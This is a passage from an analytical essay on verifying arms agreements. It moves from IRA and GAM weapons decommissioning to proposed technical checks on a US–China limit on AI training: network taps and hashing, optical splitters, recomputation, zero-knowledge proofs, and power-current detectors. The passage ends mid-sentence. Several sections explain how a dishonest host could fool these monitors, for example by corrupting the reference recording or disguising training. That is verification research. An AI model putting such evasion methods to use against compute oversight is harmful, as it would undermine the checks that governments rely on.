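The fixed number mattered most in November, when the process nearly broke down. GAM replaced its representative on the disarmament team, and the new representative announced that there were no weapons left. The monitors had seen more, but they didn't have to prove it. They had accepted 476 weapons by the end of October, so GAM still had to hand over 364, however many it said it had left. It did so by 19 December. If the IRA had stopped early and made the same claim, the commission would have had only its own estimates to dispute it with.

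GAM also accepted the publicity that the IRA refused. The Jakarta Post's *Peace monitors destroy last weapons* (2005) describes hundreds of people watching as monitors fed the last guns into a circular saw. Feith (2007), in *The Aceh Peace Process*, thought this helped the public feel safer. The publicity also suited the Indonesian army, which measured victory in captured weapons. The monitors checked the remaining Indonesian soldiers in early 2006 and found that Indonesia had fully complied, but GAM still worried about how many there were.

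### Why a partial check was enough

The deterrence condition from the first section, $p \times C > G$, helps explain why both deals survived such limited checks. In that section's example, if a political settlement cut the gain from cheating from 5 to 1, the detection probability needed for deterrence would fall from one half to one tenth.

Both settlements gave the armed group a reason to comply. Sinn Féin, the party allied with the IRA, was winning elections and wanted a place in government, and the discovery of a large IRA arsenal could have denied it that place. De Chastelain made this argument when he asked why the IRA would lie. GAM got self-government for Aceh, the right to form local parties and 70% of the revenue from the province's oil and gas. It also had little to gain from more fighting. A European official told Schulze that the army had been two or three months from defeating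 it.

Hidden rifles also mattered less than they seemed to because, as de Chastelain pointed out, anyone who wanted to resume bombing could buy fertiliser and sugar. Even a perfect count of weapons could not have removed the IRA's ability to return to violence, so monitors also had to look at its behaviour. In Aceh, the World Bank used local newspaper reports to count clashes between GAM and government forces in 2005. It found 154 clashes with 205 deaths before the agreement, and 23 clashes with four deaths in the rest of the year. Newspapers miss some incidents, but they are very unlikely to have missed a return to war.

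The weapons checks mattered to the Indonesian government, even if politics contributed much to the outcome. An earlier peace process had begun to fall apart in February 2003 when GAM failed to put its weapons beyond use. The first round of checks in September 2005 gave the government the evidence it needed that GAM was serious this time.

In Northern Ireland the checks were less decisive. Kennedy had said unionists would watch how republicans behaved in the following months. In May 2007, after Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police, Paisley entered government with the party, although he still had not seen an inventory or a photograph.

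### Weapons that stayed hidden

Within four months, the commission had to defend its claim to have received all of the IRA's weapons. The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* prints the commission's reply of January 2006. Security sources in Northern Ireland had told the commission that some IRA members had kept guns, including handguns, for personal protection and to defend their areas. The sources did not think that the quantities were large or that the leadership had approved. The Irish police had no such intelligence. The IRA's leaders questioned their commanders, who said that they had handed over everything under their control, and the commission stood by its finding. The commanders' answers were weak evidence, since anyone hiding a gun was unlikely to admit it. In October 2015 the Northern Ireland police and the intelligence service MI5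 judged that the IRA still had access to some weapons, but that its leaders remained committed to peace.

In Aceh, GAM declared 3,000 fighters, a figure that may have been too low. Schulze mentions a suspicion that GAM understated it because a larger force would have had to surrender more guns. The World Bank's interviewers found that commanders were splitting each fighter's payment between five and 20 ways. Some of the money went to widows and other victims, but most of those interviewed said that 3,000 was too few. Nobody could check the figure because GAM would not provide a list of names, fearing that Indonesia would use it to arrest members if the peace failed.

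In October 2005, the monitors noticed that GAM's commanders in East Aceh were less committed than the others. Ten years later, an armed band under a former GAM fighter, Nurdin Ismail, surrendered there and turned in its guns, some of which may have been left over from the war. The band was a problem for the police but did not reopen the conflict. In August 2025, *Aceh peace accord leaves a legacy of mutual understanding, dignity* (Tanamal, 2025) still presented the agreement as a reference for other peace talks.

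I would therefore still judge both missions favourably, but I would not accept the commission's statement that it had dealt with the whole of the IRA's arsenal. Evidence that the IRA's leaders had ordered a large reserve to be held back would change my judgement, because it would mean that they had kept the option of war. Neither the 2006 intelligence nor the 2015 assessment pointed to such a reserve.

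## Recording and recomputing the work of a declared data centre

A hall of AI chips looks much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with a finished one. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Answering requests, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training. In Daley's test case, each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Each government would want to check how the other had used its chips without revealing its own work.

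### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have announced no such arrangement. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both but called the technology AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording quoted in that article includes no limit on training and no right to inspect.

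An incident channel works only if each government reports its own failures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

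The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese version, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks only for more coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither version includes a way to check compliance. It is unclear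 whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue that month.

### From the cable to the verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record everything that enters or leaves a data centre, in a form that the monitor can store but not read. Oxford researchers had suggested a "digital perimeter" of this kind the year before. The paper quotes the US vice-president, JD Vance, who was asked in a 2025 interview about pausing dangerous AI development and replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. The device could help to settle such doubts. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits the device into a complete verification procedure.

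All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a network tap. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a short code called a hash for each group. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The tap also standardises the packets' timing and addressing so that they cannot carry messages.

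The monitor receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic and a log of which job produced which part of it. Because the monitor already has the hashes, it would notice if the host later rewrote its records. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the host has to produce both requests and exactly those 150 tokens.

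Storing all this is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a centre with 100,000 chips that outputs 200 million tokens a second, each sent with about 200 bytes of packaging. A year of that traffic is about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Putting more tokens in each message would greatly reduce the total.

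Later, the monitor picks hashes at random. The host feeds the corresponding records into an isolated computing facility, which hashes them again. If a record is missing or gives a different hash, the host has failed the check. If the hashes match, the facility reruns the declared workload to see whether it gives the recorded output. It also checks whether the workload followed the agreement's rules, for example whether it was inference and used an approved model.

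Cankaya wants the facility to contain at least three separate groups of computers: one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. All of them receive the same records, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree on it. If they disagree, the host and the monitor have to investigate. When nothing is wrong, the monitor learns only that the hashes it asked about were correct.

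The tap makes it hard for the host to get the results of a secret job out of the building, though the host can still run one. A secretly trained model is much less useful if it can't leave the building. If recomputation shows that the declared jobs were genuine and kept the chips busy, the host also had little capacity left for anything else.

The gateway described in the *Fingerprinting* paper is for data centres that serve customers, which limits its use in an agreement about training. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, and a tap on the outside line records none of it. Cankaya expects that monitors would have to either treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster internal links, perhaps recording only random samples. So the published design is better suited to confirming that a declared inference centre is not training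 than to measuring the size of a declared training run.

### Glass instead of trusted chips

The tap sits on cables that carry the host's secrets. If the monitor supplied the tap, the host would fear that it was sending out more than hashes, but a tap built by the host could send the monitor false hashes. A chip that both governments trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya advises against waiting for one. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by his account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

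His design uses optical splitters instead. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter contains no chip and no software, and either side can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the line from the tap to the monitor gives the host an identical copy of everything the monitor receives. The host also has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the copy. If the monitor's tap sent anything extra, the hashes and the copy would not match.

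The host might still worry about a signal hidden in the light itself. It can therefore put its own relay on the line, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on a schedule the host controls. This gives the monitor reason to distrust the relay, so another splitter after the relay sends a copy of its output back to the monitor's equipment, which checks that the relay passed on the hashes unchanged.

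The same approach works for the random numbers that the tap needs to standardise packets. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

With splitters, the host could continuously check what the monitor was receiving. Soviet officials at Votkinsk lacked this assurance about the American X-ray machine in 1990.

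### What 3,200 checks can find

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a host that has misreported 0.1% of its records and a monitor that checks 3,200 of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-0.999^{3200}\approx 0.96.$$

This is the sampling formula from the first section applied to a list so long that its length no longer affects the result. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day. If each request is one record, 3,200 checks would cover about one in five million, and the detection probability would still be 96%.

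The calculation assumes that the tap has seen all the traffic, that the host committed to its records before it knew which ones the monitor would pick, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking a false record exposed it only half the time, the probability would fall to about 80%.

Cheating on 0.1% of 17 billion daily requests would mean falsifying 17 million records a day. If the host falsified only 170,000 a day, one round of 3,200 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one. A month of daily rounds would raise the chance to about 62%, so even a small violation becomes risky for the host if it continues for long. Governments would still have to decide whether 170,000 false records a day mattered.

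Hardware and software faults can also cause false alarms. If they prevent one honest record in 10,000 from reproducing, a round of 3,200 checks has a 27% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya wants extensive testing beforehand to learn what the usual faults look like, and an agreed investigation to attribute each mismatch to error or cheating, but leaves open how the investigation would work. This is a serious gap, because a host that can plausibly blame every mismatch on a fault has less to fear from a failed check.

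Rounding on AI chips also causes mismatches. If a computer keeps only three significant figures and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI models do this kind of arithmetic billions of times, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together. Cankaya would have the host log these details so that the facility can repeat the additions in the same order. He has demonstrated exact recomputation on a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

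Exact recomputation matters because any tolerated difference leaves part of the output unexplained. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the unexplained part is up to 40 megabits a second in the worst case, far more than any other gap they identify in the gateway. They expect exact recomputation to close most of this gap.

### Whose computers do the recomputing

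Cankaya's three groups of computers are a compromise between letting the monitor recompute the work and letting the host do it. A zero-knowledge proof would make that choice unnecessary.

| Method | Secrecy | Cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure controlled by the monitor | The monitor's computers handle the host's plain records, so even a tiny leak matters | A small cluster at each site, heavily guarded | Exact recomputation shown on a small model |
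| Enclosure controlled by the host | The records stay on the host's own computers | Similar computing, with less need to guard against leaks | Needs chips that the monitor trusts, or new rules on what a job may contain |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the weights, but usually shows the model's structure | About 13 minutes on one chip for one pass through a medium-sized model | Shown on models of up to 13 billion parameters |

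A monitor that recomputes the work in its own enclosure knows exactly which program ran and can believe the answer, even if it doesn't trust its fastest chips. Cankaya suggests that a simple, well-understood computer could send the job to an ordinary AI chip without including the recorded output, so that the chip couldn't copy it. The simple computer would then compare the chip's output with the recorded one.

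The difficulty is keeping data secret. The monitor can tolerate a slow leak from the host's data centre, because leaking a large model that way would take years. A leak from the enclosure is more serious for the host, because the monitor's computers there would be reading weights and customers' data, and Cankaya thinks that even a few bits could matter. The enclosure might be as small as three server racks, though, so very tight security is more realistic there than across a whole data centre.

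If the host controls the enclosure, the monitor has to trust a result from its rival's machine. Cankaya and colleagues describe a proposal in which the host repeats the computation on chips that produce signed reports of what they ran. This could suit a company that lets in an outside evaluator, but rival governments would again face the problem of trusting the chip. Some researchers would instead cap the input and computation allowed for each job. A long conversation might contain a million tokens, while a large training run uses trillions, so the monitor could rule out large training runs without reading the program. This is a promising way to protect secrecy, but the caps would need a lot of testing.

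With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could prove that a model it had committed to produced the recorded output, without showing anyone else the record. Proving every request would take far too much computation, but the method is more practical than people usually assume because the monitor needs only a sample. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. At that rate, 30 such chips could produce 3,200 proofs in a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, so the same number of daily proofs would require 300 chips out of a fleet of 200,000.

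His estimate extends a measured trend far beyond the models tested, and many real requests are longer than 2,048 tokens. Even so, rounding looks like a bigger obstacle than cost. These proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding efficiently within such a proof. The host would still need the tap, because a proof about a recorded job gives no information about jobs that left no record.

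### Slow connections and erased memory

Limiting how much data a group of chips may send would also make hidden training harder, without revealing what the host's jobs contain. Inference sends out mostly text, which is small, while chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to all its weights.

In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, each chip sends about 400 kilobytes a second, nearly all of it packaging. A limit of 10 megabytes a second for every 25 chips would allow this. But a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, and sending it at that speed would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. How much the limit would slow training at the largest scale is uncertain, because researchers keep developing training methods that need less communication. A limit suited to text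 would also hinder a service that generates video.

The other measure is a proof that the host has erased a machine's memory. The monitor fills the memory with incompressible random data, then asks for pieces of it from unpredictable places, with a short deadline. A machine still holding other data would not have room for all the random data and could not answer in time. Regular erasure would remove a half-trained model building up in memory.

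Cankaya estimates that erasing the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and erasing the drives built into the servers would take several hours. In an early trial by the engineering firm Amodo Design, erasing one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough space for many copies of a large model. Keeping the drives outside the racks would help. For now the method is too slow and incomplete to rely on, and Cankaya treats it as an optional addition to the taps.

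### Guards, cables and doors

Everything so far depends on the tapped line being the only way for data to leave, which no calculation can establish from a distance. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters or leaves, including which machines they touch. Sensors would check for unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers and would send the monitor only alarms.

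Inspectors would also make random checks, examining the splitters and any seals, testing the sensors, and confirming who had made each device. If a proper examination would destroy a splitter, the host would have to be able to replace it at very short notice so that a laboratory could take it apart. Cankaya considers cameras, seals and tamper-resistant hardware useful but does not think they can replace physical guarding against a capable state.

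Small vehicles could leave the Votkinsk gate unchecked, and Cankaya accepts a similar threshold for hidden signals. He thinks cutting them to below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

If the host expelled the guards or cut the line, the hashes would stop and the monitor would know at once, but, as with North Korea's waste sites, it would not know what the host was hiding. Losing the records would be almost as bad, because a host that had deleted them, even by accident, could not show that its declaration had been true, as Iraq could not with its anthrax.

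None of this covers chips in a building that the host never declared.

### What engineers have built so far

Most of the parts exist. Companies sell network taps, and splitters are ordinary telecoms equipment. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that standardises packets at the speeds a data centre needs, though they assumed a single owner whom everybody trusts.

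Nuclear arms control has a precedent for the isolated facility. In a system called CIVET, a simple computer running jointly developed software analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Checking an AI workload is far more complex and would need more complex software, which is harder to secure.

The complete gateway remains a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in the 100,000-chip data centre they consider. They argue that dedicated hardware is fast enough and that many gateways could share the load, which seems reasonable given what stock exchanges and internet companies already do. But they acknowledge the design still needs practical tests, including attempts by security specialists to break it.

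Cankaya gives targets for the whole system but no results. He wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions, and he asks readers to point out errors in the working paper.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley thinks improving the technology could make an agreement harder to reach, because even records that seem harmless could help a rival. A series of bare confirmations that runs stayed under a limit could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and data on electricity use, such records could help a rival work out when the next model is due. A government also has to worry about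 what future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today.

So the host restricts what it provides, and the monitor becomes less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would reveal more and make the host even more reluctant. Better analysis restores some of the lost certainty, but it also makes whatever the host does provide more dangerous. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can make a deal harder to reach.

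He therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability, which means the host should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to the whole system. He writes that it is still conjecture whether filterability can be achieved against a hostile state.

The two design papers came out before Daley's article, but they contain much of an answer to it. The monitor stores only hashes, which a better AI system could not turn back into the records. Each hash has to cover enough text that nobody could guess it, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that ten tokens would be enough. The splitters let the host see everything the monitor's equipment sends out. Under Cankaya's plan, all the plain records stay inside the host's own building, and the two sides agree beforehand on the form of any result. For the data passing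 through the tap, these measures come close to what Daley asks for.

It is a weaker answer to concerns about guards and inspectors, who would learn how the building is laid out, roughly how many chips it holds and how well the host protects it. Iran's experience suggests that a government expecting an attack would care more about these details than about its customers' prompts. The number of hashes might also show how busy the centre was unless the host disguised it, and Daley worries about this kind of inference.

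The sharpest conflict is over old records. Cankaya counts it as a strength that the facility could re-examine them years later with better software, because a cheating host would have to anticipate what that software might detect. But an honest host would also have to agree to future searches without knowing how much they could reveal. Keeping the records in its own building gives the host some protection because it could refuse to run a new program, but every refusal would look suspicious.

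How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits. Cankaya doubts that knowing the total computation, or how it splits between training and inference, is enough to catch secret development, so he wants evidence that identifies every job. Daley's test case only requires showing that no large training run went undeclared. A government might accept the narrower check and refuse the broader one, even if both used the same taps.

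Daley also insists that detection come early enough to be useful, because learning of a banned run after the host has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. Cankaya's procedure lets the monitor check old records at any time but does not require frequent checks. A monitor that checked daily would complete about 90 checks before a three-month training run finished. If the monitor audited only once a year, the host could have been using the model for months by the time of the audit.

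Daley recommends that engineers from the United States and China test such systems before their governments negotiate. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began developing monitoring methods for a nuclear test ban long before the 1996 treaty. That work took two decades, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to stand in for the data centre and another for the facility that checks it. The two governments could try that without first agreeing to any limits.

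## Measuring the power and current of declared chips

A network tap records only what passes along its cable, so it misses any job that sends nothing out of the building. But every calculation on a chip draws current, whether or not the host declares the calculation, and a sensor around the power cable can measure that current without relying on the chip or its software.

### Why the sensor sits outside the chip

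AI chips already report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second from nine Nvidia chip models. A program that learned from these readings could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though its accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. But the readings reach the monitor through software that the host controls, so the host could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. The method therefore needs hardware that stops the host from tampering with the readings, which AI chips don't yet have.

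An outside sensor avoids this problem. *PowerAlert* (2017), a system for detecting tampering with a computer's software, used a loop around the processor's power supply line for the same reason. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that engineers can design separate sensors purely for security and fit them to existing chips. A flaw in an AI chip's own hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

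As with the network tap, both sides would have to examine the sensor's design and take some sensors apart. Precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, and so millions of sensors. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Recordings of electrical current can also reveal secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. A host would therefore have good reason to insist that the raw recordings stay in its building, as the traffic records do in Cankaya's design.

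### A detector that learns only permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not learned from. Disguised training was harder to detect. For one type of disguise that was missing from the program's examples, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights.

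Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest recording the power pattern of permitted work instead. An inspector would measure a chip's power while reading the code it was running to confirm that it was permitted. After that, the monitor would need only the power readings, and would investigate if they departed from the recorded pattern. This should be harder to fool, because a hidden job would have to look like the particular work the host had declared, not just unlike training.

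Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier test of this idea with an outside sensor, so he ran one on an H200. He clamped a coil around the chip's power cable and took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The permitted activities were idling, processing prompts and generating answers. The prohibited activity was training, which he ran both undisguised and disguised in five ways.

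Kimpson's program cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features of its pattern, ignoring the overall strength of the current. It learns only from windows of permitted work, which it repeatedly splits at random. A window counts as unusual if it takes few splits to isolate. He set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work exceeded.

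The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including every type of disguise. On the test day, it also flagged 0.6% of permitted windows spent generating answers and 0.1% of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over the test day, setting it to raise an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The day's recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the detector caught the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 episodes began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. All 188 used the same type of disguise, so the continuous test covers a narrower range of disguises than the test on single windows.

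### One alarm in 8.8 hours

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came, and was generating answers for less than half an hour. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With $t = 0.475$, this chance is 5% when $\lambda$ is about 6.3. The result for busy chips is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate from zero to six an hour.

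Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large data centre, since 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. A big training run should show up on thousands of chips at once, so the monitor could perhaps ignore isolated alarms. Kimpson had only one chip and could not test this.

An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the host did not declare. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI calculations, and it also flagged a training job that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

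A program that learns from examples of training can support a more specific accusation. Kimpson's version, fitted to the same chip, also caught all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during non-AI work, but it raised three false alarms during the half hour of generating answers. Such programs may also work poorly on recordings unlike those they learned from. Kimpson fitted two more to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own. The one that had learned from disguised training caught his hardest disguised run but also labelled all of his permitted prompt-reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed that run completely. The two sets of recordings differed in sampling rate and filtering, which may explain some of these errors.

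### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on recordings of permitted work, which he calls the reference. The detector treats anything missing from the reference as prohibited. When he left idle time and prompt-reading out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The monitor would quickly notice the problem and could make a new recording.

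A smaller mistake had worse consequences. Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to define normal activity for the detector, but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The detector therefore rated idle time as very unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that training fell below it too. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an outside observer would have thought it was working perfectly.

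A dishonest host could cause the same failure by training while the monitor was making the reference. In one test, a minute and a half of training among about half an hour of threshold recordings was enough to make the detector miss the best-disguised run entirely.

The monitor needs far more access while making the reference than afterwards, because somebody has to confirm that the chip runs only the declared work for the whole recording. Reading the code is one way, but Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may come to guard AI code as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Recomputing a declared job could confirm that it gave the recorded output, but not that nothing else was running beside it.

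Inspectors would need more than one visit to record a reference. With a reference recorded over about four minutes of answer-generating on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that day's run. References recorded over several days were much more stable. The host would also need a new recording for each new kind of work, since the detector flagged all prompt-reading when the reference did not include it. The American inspectors who took benchmark neutron readings at Soviet missile bases in 1989 had an easier task because they only had to tell apart two types of missile, neither of which changed from month to month. A company that keeps releasing new models might have to readmit inspectors for each one.

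The monitor can test a finished detector by having the chip run known training. In Kimpson's recordings, a working detector flagged all of the undisguised training, while the one with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But a detector can pass this test and still miss disguised training. After the minute and a half of training had corrupted the threshold, the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the disguised run. Because a pass only shows that the detector can catch work like the test job, the monitor also needs to test it on training that closely resembles permitted work. The host would have to consent to these tests, because they involve running the training that the agreement prohibits.

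### What total power can rule out

An agreement might instead limit the amount of computation. A power meter seems well suited to checking this, since every operation uses energy. Over a given period,

$$E = rC + E_0,$$

where $E$ is the total energy, $C$ the number of operations, $r$ the average energy per operation and $E_0$ the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only $E$. Suppose 100 units of energy went into computation and each operation cost between one and two units. The chip could then have done anything from 50 to 100 operations, and a host that declared 50 could have done twice as many.

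Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold across their tests, depending on details of the calculation that the host controls. They express the hidden work that a meter cannot rule out as a share of the work the chip could do in the whole period using the declared type of arithmetic. Even if the monitor can confirm that type, the worst-case share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because a chip does some types of arithmetic faster than others. This is a cautious upper limit, because it combines the worst value of each uncertain quantity, and there may be no real job that reaches them all at once. But in a direct test, they hid work equal to a share of 0.41 without raising the total energy above what an honest host might have used.

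Recomputing the declared work shows how much energy it should have used. This lowers the limit on hidden work from about 1 to 0.34 of the chip's full capacity, but only if the monitor knows what clock speed the chip was running at. No method ready for use can establish the clock speed without trusting the host. With further assumptions, including that any hidden work resembles one of the two AI calculations measured, the limit falls to 0.059. Over a year, a limit of 0.34 would allow about four months of hidden work at full capacity, and 0.059 would allow about three weeks.

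These weak limits don't contradict Kimpson's nearly perfect detection, because the two papers answer different questions. His detector looks for a change in the pattern of the current to identify the kind of work running. Adding up the energy discards that pattern, and two very different jobs can use the same total. For the same reason, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a steady load of ten megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw, does not show that a building contains AI chips.

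If the agreement bans training on certain chips, the pattern of the current may be enough to verify compliance. But if it allows training runs up to a certain size, as in Daley's test case, the reference has to include training. A host could then declare a small run, carry out a large one, and produce a current that looked permitted throughout. The monitor would need to know how much computation took place, and power alone is a poor measure of that.

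### From one chip to a data centre

Metering a whole building would take far fewer sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea on simulated data. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging updates, which uses less. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with it. Ordinary inference doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

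The meter has to be fast enough to catch this. If it averages over $\tau$ seconds, a cycle that repeats $f$ times a second keeps only a fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|$$

of its size. With one cycle a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, but averaging over a full second leaves nothing. The simulated meter worked if it took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second.

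When the host did not disguise its training, the method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day caught 87% of training runs even against the most effective of the eight disguises tested, with a false alarm on about one in a thousand days when the host was honest. In a small experiment with real training, the same disguise also required 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. Disguise therefore lowers the host's gain from cheating in the deterrence condition, even when it evades detection.

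The simulation may be too favourable to the monitor, because the researchers had to design its model of inference and have not checked it against a working data centre. Some permitted jobs have a regular cycle and could set off the detector. Equipment that evens out a data centre's demand on the electricity grid could also remove the rhythm, in which case the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips. The researchers plan to test real training on several chips, but do not yet have the hardware.

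Kimpson's experiment with the real chip was also small. His model had 168 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than a trillion-parameter model, and no other chips shared the work or the power cable. His permitted work came from this one model, whereas a commercial data centre may serve many models to customers whose demands change by the hour. The energy measurements came from single A100s and relied on the chips' own readings instead of an outside meter. Nobody has extended the resulting limits to a building full of chips.

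Kimpson also did not adjust the disguises to his detector or test the type that had most weakened the earlier classifiers. A government that wanted to cheat could study the detector and try disguises until one worked.

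## Undeclared chips and data centres

A host could let monitors tap every cable and measure every chip in its declared data centres, pass every check, and still train a banned model in an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore sets a separate goal of showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that they concentrate on controlling known chips and pay less attention to finding unknown ones.

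Monitors can account for chips by comparing the number made with the number they can locate, or they can search the host's territory for undeclared sites. Accounting can show how many chips are missing but not where they are. Searching can locate hidden sites, though monitors can't be sure they have found them all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours accounting, because very few factories make the chips and because newer training methods let many small sites replace one large one. Accounting also makes the search easier, since monitors who follow every new chip from the factory only have to find the hidden stock that existed when the agreement began.

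### Accounting for chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A host that buys its chips abroad therefore can't withhold the production records. A host with its own chip factories can withhold them, although monitors could check its production figures against the memory and machines it bought.

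Sales records track chips from the factory to the first buyer. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only three million chips, about 15% of the world total, to specific buildings, but it was looking only for the largest sites. Customs data can show chips crossing borders, but they depend on what the shipper declared and don't track chips within a country.

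From such records a monitor can calculate

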